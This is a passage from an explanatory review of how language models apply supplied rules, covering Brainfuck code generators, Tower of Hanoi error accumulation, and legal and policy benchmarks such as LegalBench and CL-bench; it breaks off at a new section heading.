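For tasks in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the program they needed. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and their prompt did not suggest it.

Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck solutions by hand. The fourth problem was to add two whole numbers, and Opus's handwritten 1,884-character program failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a library of Python functions for producing Brainfuck and used it to generate a 24,500-character program, which passed. It kept using the library on later problems.

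One of these functions adds the contents of one cell to another. In simplified form, it might look like this:

```
def move_to(source, target):
    goto(source)
    write("[-")
    goto(target)
    write("+")
    goto(source)
    write("]")
```

Here, `goto` writes however many `<` or `>` commands are needed to reach a cell. If the pointer is already at cell 1, `move_to(1, 0)` writes `[-<+>]`, which does the same job as the loop in the earlier example. To add cell 40 to cell 3, the program needs 37 steps to the left and 37 back. Python counts these correctly every time, but a model that writes them itself can easily miscount, and one missing step makes the program change the wrong cell.

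The choice of Python did not matter much. Opus solved 64 Brainfuck problems with Python, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, and GPT-5.4 solved between 77 and 79 with each language.

Sharma and colleagues then forbade the two strongest agents from generating code this way. On Brainfuck, Opus solved 27 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Scores on Befunge-98 also fell sharply. Sharma and colleagues report on the project's website that the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare. The Whitespace result is surprising because Opus normally used a generator there from the first problem, and they warn in the paper that ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt Whitespace programs.

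The ban also took away the agents' command line, which they normally used to test programs as well as to run Python. The paper does not explain how they tested their work without it. Poorer testing may have caused some of the drop of 37 to 50 problems, so the drop probably overstates how much the generators contributed.

Even so, the agents solved about a third of the Brainfuck problems by writing the code directly. Only 20 of the 80 problems are at the easiest level, so Opus must have solved at least seven harder ones and GPT-5.4 at least nine. No model tested in *EsoLang-Bench* had solved any problem above the easiest level.

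### Written advice and working code

If the weaker agents had simply not thought of writing a generator, telling them to do so should have helped. Sharma and colleagues gave three of them detailed written advice, based mainly on Opus's successful work. It told them to write Python that generates the code, to store numbers digit by digit, and to test negative numbers and zero. In a further condition, the agents received the advice together with working Python code, but no solutions to the problems. They solved the following numbers of problems:

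| Language | Agent's model | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| | Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Befunge-98 | Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| | Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made little difference. The agents had a correct description of what to do but could not carry it out, like Ryle's chess pupil. The code greatly helped Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini but not Haiku, which could not build working solutions even from ready-made parts.

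The Brainfuck code already contained functions for arithmetic and for printing numbers, which are among the hardest parts of many of the problems. Sonnet's rise from 12 to 64 is therefore better evidence that it can use a Python library than that it can work out the consequences of Brainfuck's rules. For Befunge-98, the only code was a simulator for testing programs, and the agents could already run Befunge-98 programs as often as they liked. GPT-5.4 mini still solved 49 more problems with the simulator added than with the advice alone. The Python simulator may have been easier to use for repeated tests, but Sharma and colleagues did not investigate this.

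### Whether a generator applies the rules

An agent that writes Python to generate Brainfuck still has to apply Brainfuck's rules, because it must build them into the generator. To write `move_to`, the agent must work out that the loop will repeat until the source cell is empty, and that the pointer must be back at that cell when the loop checks it. If it gets either wrong, every program that uses the function is likely to fail. The agent works this out once, for any pair of cells, and Python repeats the result thousands of times. This resembles adding in base 7 by converting to base 10 and back.

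The experiments suggest that trial and error alone is not enough for an agent to find a working function, even though the interpreter shows whether each attempt succeeds. When Sharma and colleagues varied the number of trial runs, Opus solved more problems when allowed more runs, but Haiku remained near the bottom even with no limit. Another run helps little unless the agent understands why the program failed.

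How an agent produced a program does not matter to a user who needs it to work, and human programmers also rely on software to translate their code into machine instructions. But a researcher may want to know how reliably a model can apply unfamiliar rules without such help, and the same question arises when a model solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with code instead of listing the moves. For that narrower question, the 29 Brainfuck problems GPT-5.4 solved under the ban are more informative than the 79 it solved with a generator.

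## Carrying out a known procedure over many steps

The agents that generated Brainfuck with Python could leave the repetitive work to a program that made no mistakes. But a model that carries out a long procedure by itself can fail even when it has the right procedure and every step is easy. Researchers have studied this mainly with puzzles, especially the Tower of Hanoi, in which a three-line rule produces hundreds or thousands of moves. The reasoning models of 2025 could write a program for the rule but usually failed at about eight disks when they had to list the moves themselves.

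### Rules that GPT-4 could write but not apply

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues reported an early form of the problem in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023). They gave GPT-4 a few inputs and outputs and asked for the rule connecting them. A conventional program applied each proposed rule to the examples, and GPT-4 revised the rule if the results were wrong. In the MiniSCAN dataset, the inputs are commands in a tiny invented language and the outputs are the action sequences they stand for. The program solved more than 80 per cent of the tasks when it applied GPT-4's final rules to new commands, but GPT-4 solved almost none when it applied the rules itself.

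A task counted as solved only if every new command was translated correctly, so the fall to almost zero doesn't mean that GPT-4 got nearly every command wrong. When it translated the commands directly from the examples, without stating a rule, it got 61.7 per cent of them right but solved no task. MiniSCAN was also the hardest case, because its rules often apply to their own output. Qiu and colleagues found smaller drops on the other three datasets.

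### The Tower of Hanoi

The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of *N* disks on the left peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to get the whole stack to the right peg. A short procedure always works:

1. Move the top *N* − 1 disks to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the right peg.
3. Move the *N* − 1 disks from the middle peg to the right peg.

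Steps 1 and 3 are smaller versions of the same puzzle, so the player solves them with the same procedure, changing the pegs, until there is only one disk to move. With three disks, numbered from 1 (smallest) to 3, the solution is:

| Move | Disk | To | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 3, 2, 1 | | |
| 1 | 1 | right | 3, 2 | | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
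| 3 | 1 | middle | 3 | 2, 1 | |
| 4 | 3 | right | | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | right | 1 | | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | right | | | 3, 2, 1 |

If *M*(*N*) is the number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks, then *M*(*N*) = 2*M*(*N* − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so *N* disks take 2^*N* − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but the procedure stays the same.

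### Collapse at about eight disks

The results in *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by a team at Apple in June 2025, started a long dispute. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The prompt explained the rules and showed a solution for three disks. The models had to list every move without using tools, and a simulator checked the list. Solutions could be longer than necessary but could not include any illegal moves.

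Claude solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time. The models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks and was close to zero beyond that. In the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 or 50. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

The researchers then made this a rule-supplied test by adding the procedure to the prompt as pseudocode (an informal version of a program), but the models still failed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because following a procedure should be much easier than discovering one. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have already known the procedure and gained little from reading it again. In that case, they had trouble executing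 the procedure rather than recalling it.

To check whether familiarity explained the result, the researchers repeated the test on Checker Jumping. The puzzle starts with a row of red checkers on the left, the same number of blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them. The player must swap the two colours by sliding and jumping checkers forwards. Supplying pseudocode again made little difference. But this pseudocode tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, so the model still has to search for the solution. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can follow a procedure that specifies each step.

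### Whether the models ran out of room

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the experiments mostly measured limits on answer length. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 12-disk solution (40,950 tokens) but not the 13-disk one (81,910). The revised Apple paper accordingly leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

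Output limits cannot explain the collapse at eight disks, though, because the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which fits the size of each puzzle to the model's output limit, puts the figure at 3,060. An earlier version of Lawsen's analysis put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have matched the results, but it assumed that a model writes out all its moves so far at every step. Commenters pointed out that the models don't do this, and Lawsen revised the argument.

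The revised explanation is that models stop early to keep their answers short. In someone else's replication, a model said it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This can explain why a list of moves ends too soon, but not why it includes an illegal move before that point.

Lawsen was right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which actors and their agents must cross a river and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet the original experiment counted the models' answers as failures. The Apple researchers removed these cases and noted that the models had already begun to fail with three pairs, a version that takes only 11 moves to solve.

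### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, in the programming language Lua. The program needs only a few lines, such as:

```
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print("disk " .. n .. ": " .. from .. " to " .. to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end
```

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact accuracy figure and acknowledges running too few trials for a firm one.

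The result makes it very unlikely that the models failed at eight disks because they didn't know the procedure. It doesn't show that they could carry out the procedure themselves, because a computer makes all 32,767 moves. The program is also weaker evidence of application than the Brainfuck generators, because a model can recall nearly all of the Hanoi program from memory. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point when they compare a model using tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration.

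Srivastava and colleagues report in *BeyondBench* that GPT-5's overall accuracy across 44 kinds of task fell by 16.81 per cent without tools, while the much smaller GPT-5-nano's fell by 43.95 per cent.

### How small errors add up

Errors add up over a list of moves as they do over the columns of a long sum. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets all *T* moves right with probability *p*^*T*. This gives the following chances of solving the whole puzzle:

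| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would therefore fail on ten disks about two times out of three. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at one size would succeed about 81 per cent of the time with one more disk, then 66, 43, 18 and 3 per cent as more disks are added, even if its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

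This explains why a sudden collapse isn't by itself a sign that a model lacks the procedure, but it doesn't explain the Apple results in detail. If the first error comes at about move 50 on average, the accuracy per move is about 98 per cent. At that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only about 53 per cent of the time, but Claude almost always solved it. Claude also sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. Its accuracy per move evidently depended on the puzzle's size.

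Randomness in how a model picks each token does not alone explain the errors either. The Apple researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable token, and it did slightly worse. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2 per cent at the usual setting.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) found that the formula for independent errors fits tasks of this kind poorly. In its version of the Tower of Hanoi, models had to give the first *c* moves for ten disks, which were numbered at random so that a memorized list would be wrong. The prompt supplied a rule that needs no recursion. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the rightmost 1. If that is the last digit, it moves the smallest disk; if second to last, the second smallest; and so on. Moves 1 to 7 are 1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110 and 111 in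 binary, so if disk 1 is the smallest, the model moves disks 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, as in the three-disk solution. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still became much less accurate as *c* grew.

Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to noise in attention, the mechanism by which a language model's network determines which earlier tokens affect the next one. Each step depends on only a few tokens, but the network also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. In their model, the resulting errors build up with the length of the task until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. The formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which an error can plausibly go. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

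accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at 50 steps, 63 per cent at 100 and 22 per cent at 200. If errors were independent and accuracy at 100 steps were also 63 per cent, it would be 80 per cent at 50 steps and 40 per cent at 200. The new curve stays high for longer and then falls faster, which is closer to Claude's results.

Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the models fail because noise accumulates, not because their reasoning collapses. The formula's good fit is only indirect evidence of this, since many curves with two adjustable parameters would decline in roughly the same way as the data. They report that a version with uncorrelated errors fits about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt made the model use one fixed method.

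### One move at a time

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether shorter answers would help by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still failed at about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress.

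This is further evidence against output limits as the cause, but it doesn't rule out accumulated errors, because Gemini still had to get all 255 moves right. Restarting from the middle also adds the difficulty of working out how far the procedure has got. With only ten trials at each size, a model that never succeeded could still have a true success rate of up to about 25 per cent.

On River Crossing, the same model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves, so a long list of moves is not enough to make a model fail. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where few solutions exist.

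Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, divided the work into single moves. Each request to the model contained the current position and a strategy for choosing a correct move, and asked for one move and the new position. A conventional program passed the position on to the next request, so the model didn't have to keep track of anything. They tested o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, without tools, on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping.

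On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent on any step. Such errors are easy to remove by asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. If the errors are independent, a majority of nine answers will be wrong at most about 0.03 per cent of the time. Pushkin and Abbé cite work by Meyerson and colleagues (2025), who combined single steps with voting to complete a million-step Hanoi task without an error. Language models can therefore get past the barrier at eight disks when other software organizes the work.

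Voting was much less effective on Checker Jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves with *n* checkers of each colour. The models made almost no errors on most steps but were wrong more than half the time on a few. On those steps, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96 per cent of the puzzles with 16 checkers of each colour (288 moves) but none with 15 (255 moves), so length was not the main obstacle.

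When the models failed on these hard steps, they usually chose the right move but copied the new position wrongly, for example by leaving one "R" out of a long row of them. Different models had trouble with different steps. Pushkin and Abbé suggested numbering the checkers to prevent copying errors, but did not test this.

Their own remedy, LEAD, first asks for several independent answers to the next step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If not, it asks the model to continue for eight steps, both from the current position and from the one before, and lets these longer continuations vote. This can get the model past a hard step by approaching it from further back. In one case, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. The methods solved the following percentages of Checker Jumping puzzles:

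| Model | Checkers a side | Single steps | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0 | 100 | 84 |

LEAD is not always better than voting, as the results for Qwen3 show, and it uses many tokens. GPT-5.2 needed about 43.5 million for each attempt at the puzzle with 17 checkers a side, which takes 323 moves. A short program could solve the same puzzle almost instantly. The method is more interesting for long tasks that nobody can reduce to a program.

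### Simple procedures on long inputs

Models can also have trouble with much simpler procedures than these. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. They told it to assume that the answer is "true", read from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. For the sequence 4, 9, −2, 7, the answer changes to "false" at −2 and remains "false" at 7.

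These instructions helped on short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. The researchers use this result in a philosophical argument about what it takes to follow a rule. It is weak evidence about models in general, because they gave the scanning instructions to only one model, which was two years old and had not been trained in long reasoning.

They also supplied a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked for a record of every step. Full records of this kind were also the hardest part of the tests with redefined operators. Qwen3-32B, with its long reasoning switched off, got 90 per cent of the five-digit sums right and 39 per cent of the 35-digit sums. The records suggest that this drop was not another case of accumulating errors. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record, and over all lengths the model recorded the right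 carry 49.4 per cent of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

In one example, the model had to add 55,900 and 40,560. It wrote 0 for every digit of the result, and its final step would have given 100,000, but it answered 96,460, which is correct. It must have found the sum in some other way, so its score measures ordinary skill at addition more than its ability to follow the supplied procedure. A correct answer on a test that supplies the rule therefore doesn't prove that the model used the rule.

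### Newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. They report that accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped sharply, often by more than 50 per cent, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

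Utsho and colleagues argue that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt collapse points to unreliable shortcuts. But under their formula *p*^*T*, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right and *T* is the number of steps, a model that follows the right algorithm with rare slips also collapses abruptly. People make such slips too. For example, the paper's own worked solution to a two-jug water-measuring puzzle stops one pour short of the target.

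Nobody appears to have published results on these puzzles for the strongest models of late 2026. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (October 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tests agents on long tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 of the 77 tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 15. In the first 40 steps of long runs, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28 per cent for the newer GPT-6 Astra. But the agents have to work out the procedure themselves, so many of their failures may come from poor plans.

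## Deciding cases under statutes and invented rulebooks

Applying legal rules constantly requires deciding whether the facts fit a rule's terms, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi nobody has to decide whether an object counts as a disk. Law teachers have long treated stating a rule and applying it as separate skills. American law students learn to answer exam questions in four parts, known as IRAC: the issue the facts raise, the rule that governs it, the application of the rule to the facts, and the conclusion.

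Early tests of language models on law used short questions about real or invented statutes. In more recent tests, the model gets a long document describing a legal system, a game or a company's policy, and has to act on what it reads. On one large test of this kind, the best models of late 2025 failed more than three-quarters of the tasks, although missing a single detail was enough to fail a task.

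### Stating a rule, reaching a result and explaining it

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) is a large collection of legal tasks that tests the parts of IRAC separately. In a recall task, the model states a rule, such as the requirements for a class action (a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of many). In a conclusion task, it reads facts and gives only the legal result. In an application task, it explains how the rule leads from the facts to the result.

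One of the conclusion tasks concerns diversity jurisdiction. American federal courts can hear a dispute between citizens of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake. Suppose a woman from Ohio sues a man from Texas for $50,000 over a car crash and for $40,000 over an unpaid loan. A federal court can hear the case, because a plaintiff may add together separate claims against the same defendant. If she had lent the money to a different Texan, who had nothing to do with the crash, she could not add the claims together, and neither would be large enough alone.

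A model that answers "yes" to the first case may have added the two claims, relied only on the parties living in different states, or guessed, which would be right half the time. An explanation can distinguish these possibilities if it shows that $50,000 and $40,000 add up to $90,000, instead of only repeating the rule and stating that the facts satisfy it.

### From invented statutes to tax returns

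With a real statute, a wrong answer may come from a faulty memory of the law. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested the strongest GPT-3 model on short cases under the US tax code. The model beat the best earlier results but made clear errors, and its knowledge of the actual statutes was imperfect.

They therefore wrote simple artificial statutes that the model could not have seen in training. For example, a statute might state that every "teck" is a "dorv" and that section 2 applies to every dorv. Anyone told that Ann is a teck can work out that section 2 applies to her without knowing any law. GPT-3 did poorly even on such simple questions. Ignorance of the law cannot have been the reason, because the prompt included the statute.

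That result is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 came before reasoning models and was much weaker than any leading model of 2026. Today's tests of tax work are far more demanding. In *DAYJOB*, a 2026 test by Surge AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, an attempt passes only if it scores at least 95 per cent on the grading criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing on 10.8 per cent of attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed on 9.6 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, which solved 49 of the 50 unpublished physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*, passed on 4.8 per cent.

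These scores don't mean that models have become worse at reading statutes since 2023, because tax work also involves finding figures in documents, deciding which of them count and filling in forms. An error in any of these steps can make an attempt fail. A tax return therefore has more chances for error than the physics problems, which each had a single answer to check.

### Laws for an imaginary country

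The most extensive test of applying unfamiliar rules is CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026. Its name stands for "context learning", or learning from material in the prompt. The benchmark has 500 contexts (bodies of such material), with 1,899 tasks and 31,607 grading criteria. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. The average input is about 10,400 tokens long, and about half of the tasks build on the solutions to earlier ones.

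To stop models from answering from memory, the experts invented some material, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country, with its own principles and precedents. They altered some real material, for example by changing a scientific definition, and also used real material that was obscure or very recent, such as the manual for a new product. Without this material, a model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks, so it could rarely answer from its training data alone.

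This makes CL-bench a very large test of applying supplied rules, but only the second method produces altered rules. The main results group tasks by subject, not by method, so readers can't tell from them how much of the difficulty came from remembered answers interfering.

Dou and colleagues tested ten models, all with long reasoning. A task counted as solved only if the answer met every criterion. The "rule systems" category covers laws and regulations, game mechanics, technical standards, invented mathematics and new programming languages. The scores for six of the models, and the average for all ten, were as follows, in per cent:

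| Model | All tasks | Rule systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 17.2 |
| o3 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| Average of ten | 17.2 | 17.3 |

Rule systems were about as hard as the benchmark as a whole, but scores within the category varied widely by subject. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks on laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 per cent. Most models solved fewer than 15 per cent of the tasks on invented mathematics.

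In another category, models had to discover the rule themselves from data or by exploring a simulated environment. They solved about 12 per cent of these tasks on average, and Dou and colleagues conclude that finding a rule is harder than applying one. But in the more detailed scores, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 per cent of the tasks based on experimental data, which is better than its score on rule systems. The low average came from tasks based on observational records and simulations, which may be hard for other reasons.

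### A drone delivery that failed

One task in the paper shows what a failure can look like. The model receives technical documentation for a fictional fleet of delivery drones, covering functions for navigation, cargo and safety. It must turn an operator's requests into a list of commands, using only documented functions, and it must refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative. The operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusty wind, and demands that the model call `force_launch_override()`, a function that doesn't exist, to skip the safety checks.

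Gemini 3 Pro noticed this and refused to use it. But the alternative it offered left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the documentation requires for a legal flight, and did not specify the drone or the destination. The response met two of the four criteria in this simplified version of the task.

Gemini had evidently read the documentation, because it could tell that a function was missing from it. But checking whether a named function exists is a simple search. To remember the airspace request, the model had to recognize that a rule applied when nobody had mentioned it. Similarly, someone asked for the number of days between 1 February and 1 March 2100 has to apply the leap-year rule without being told to.

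### What all-or-nothing grading does

Gemini's half-right answer scored zero, the same as a blank page. With four criteria this matters less than on a typical CL-bench task, which has 16.6. If the criteria are independent, the chances multiply as they do for a list of Hanoi moves, so a model's chance of solving the whole task is:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | 4 criteria | 17 criteria | 50 criteria |
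|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 92% | 72% | 24% | 2% |
| 95% | 81% | 42% | 8% |
| 98% | 92% | 71% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 84% | 61% |

A model that met each criterion 92 per cent of the time would solve about a quarter of the typical tasks, roughly the same share as GPT-5.1. Raising that rate to 98 per cent would nearly triple its score, so a large gain on the leaderboard could come from a modest improvement in the answers.

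GPT-5.1 probably met fewer than 92 per cent of the criteria, because that figure treats the criteria as independent and errors probably cluster. A model that misreads one provision may fail every criterion that depends on it. The score of 23.7 is compatible with a wide range of figures. If every task had 16.6 criteria, GPT-5.1 could have met anywhere from 24 per cent of them, if each failed answer missed all of its criteria, to 95 per cent, if each missed only one.

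Allowing one mistake can greatly increase the pass rate. A model with a 92 per cent chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria meets all 20 only 19 per cent of the time, but meets at least 19 of them 52 per cent of the time. Surge AI's 95 per cent threshold would allow one miss on a list of 20 equally weighted criteria, but none on a list of 19.

BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life* reports that a looser grading threshold on CL-bench Life, a sister test that uses messy everyday material, raised every model's score but left their ranking unchanged. Strict grading is therefore a reasonable way to compare models, though it is a poor measure of how much of an answer was right.

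The strict rule is fairer for some criteria than for others. A drone flight that carries hazardous material without airspace clearance is illegal, even if the rest of the flight plan is sound. Other criteria concern the completeness or format of an answer, and a user might hardly notice a failure on one of them.

Strict grading also magnifies the grader's mistakes. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and people who checked 100 of its evaluations found more than 90 per cent accurate. If a grader wrongly rejected just 1 per cent of the criteria that an answer met, a perfect answer to a task with 17 criteria would fail about 16 per cent of the time.

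GPT-5.1 was also the top-scoring model, so it may have favoured its own answers. Dou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max grade answers too, and both agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers take this as a sign of no noticeable bias. But GPT-5.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by only 2.6 points, and disagreement on up to a tenth of the judgments is enough to allow a bias of that size.

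### Rules to look up and rules to interpret

On CL-bench, models did much better at legal tasks in the rule-systems category than at legal-advice tasks, which belong to another category. In the rule-systems tasks, the context resembles a reference manual, and the model has to find the provision that covers the case. The legal-advice tasks require it to identify the parties, weigh evidence and reason from general principles. For Qwen 3 Max, the gap was more than 25 points.

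The number of criteria probably explains little of this gap. Tasks in the first category have 14.6 criteria on average and tasks in the second have 16.7. If models met each criterion 92 per cent of the time, they would score 30 and 25 per cent. The actual gap is larger, which suggests that the models had more trouble matching the facts to the terms of a rule than finding the rule, as a lawyer would expect. The tasks also differ in other ways, and nobody has measured how people do on either kind.

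Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in failed answers. An answer could contain several kinds, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| Model | Ignored the context | Misused the context | Wrong format | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.3 | 61.5 | 35.3 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 40.3 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 66.1 | 60.0 | 38.4 | 1.2 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 66.3 | 63.0 | 45.8 | 0.3 |

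A model ignores the context when it overlooks something it needed from the document, as Gemini did with the airspace request. It misuses the context when it takes the relevant passage into account but interprets or applies it wrongly. Among failed answers, the stronger models ignored the context less often than the weaker ones but misused it about as often. Because the stronger models also had fewer failed answers, they made fewer errors of both kinds overall. Progress up to late 2025 had apparently helped more with finding the relevant rule than with applying it correctly.

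More than a third of GPT-5.1's failed answers were in the wrong format. A wrong format is a failure to follow an instruction, but it is weak evidence of whether a model can decide a case under a new law. The failure categories overlap, so we can't tell from the percentages how many answers failed on format alone.

Results were worse on longer documents. Claude Opus 4.5's solving rate fell by more than 20 points between the shortest inputs and the longest. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to give a model a real statute book or the rulebook for a game that takes hours to play.

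The CL-bench paper describes models from 2025, so its 23.7 per cent doesn't measure the best models of late 2026. CL-bench Life tested twelve models, and the somewhat newer GPT-5.5 led with 22.2 per cent. Its tasks are different, so the similar score doesn't mean progress stopped. Epoch AI charts results from the original benchmark's public leaderboard and uses the same all-or-nothing solving rate as its headline figure, so later scores need the same careful reading.

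### Company policies, with and without reasoning

Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score on CL-bench surprisingly little, from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared reasoning with no reasoning, and also tested whether extra training could replace reasoning.

Their model was a Korean business assistant with 27 billion parameters. It read a company policy, a list of software tools and a customer's request, then chose one of seven actions: answer, ask for a missing fact, ask the customer to confirm, use one tool, use several tools, pass the case to a person, or refuse.

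On 2,800 cases like those in the model's training, reasoning brought no measurable benefit. The model chose correctly 93.5 per cent of the time when it reasoned and 94.1 per cent when it picked an action immediately. Reasoning took a median of about nine seconds, compared with less than a tenth of a second for an immediate choice. The model was also less consistent when it reasoned. After a restart, it changed its decision in 3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent when it chose immediately.

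For unfamiliar policies, the researchers needed cases with indisputable answers, which were hard to get. They first had two commercial models label cases based on real statutes and company documents. The models' labels agreed poorly, scoring 0.47 and 0.40 on two sets of cases, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many cases were meant to test whether a request called for a tool, but the documents often didn't settle this.

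Han and colleagues determined the correct answer to each case before its text was written. They wrote a program that goes through a fixed list of conditions, such as whether the request is prohibited or a fact is missing, and selects exactly one action. Other language models then turned each set of conditions into a policy and a request without seeing the answer. Further checks removed cases where the text had left out a condition or could be read in more than one way.

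In one published example, a customer asks about the status of a life insurance claim, and the two versions differ only in the assistant's notes. The assistant should look up the status with a tool if the notes don't give it, but simply answer if they show that the documents are under review. A model that overlooks this difference gets at most one version right.

On the 300 cases in this test, reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 70.7 to 88.0 per cent when it gave its choice as a single code, and from 70.7 to 85.3 per cent when it wrote a structured record for other software to read. With the single code, the model got both versions right in 24 of 30 matched pairs with reasoning, compared with 11 without.

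The model had practised the familiar decisions and could make them at once, but it had to work out the unfamiliar ones and could not reliably tell which was which. The researchers tried a system that reasoned only when the model was not confident in its immediate choice. This reached 85.7 per cent while reasoning in about half of the cases, but the model was confident and wrong in many of the others.

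### Whether training can replace reasoning

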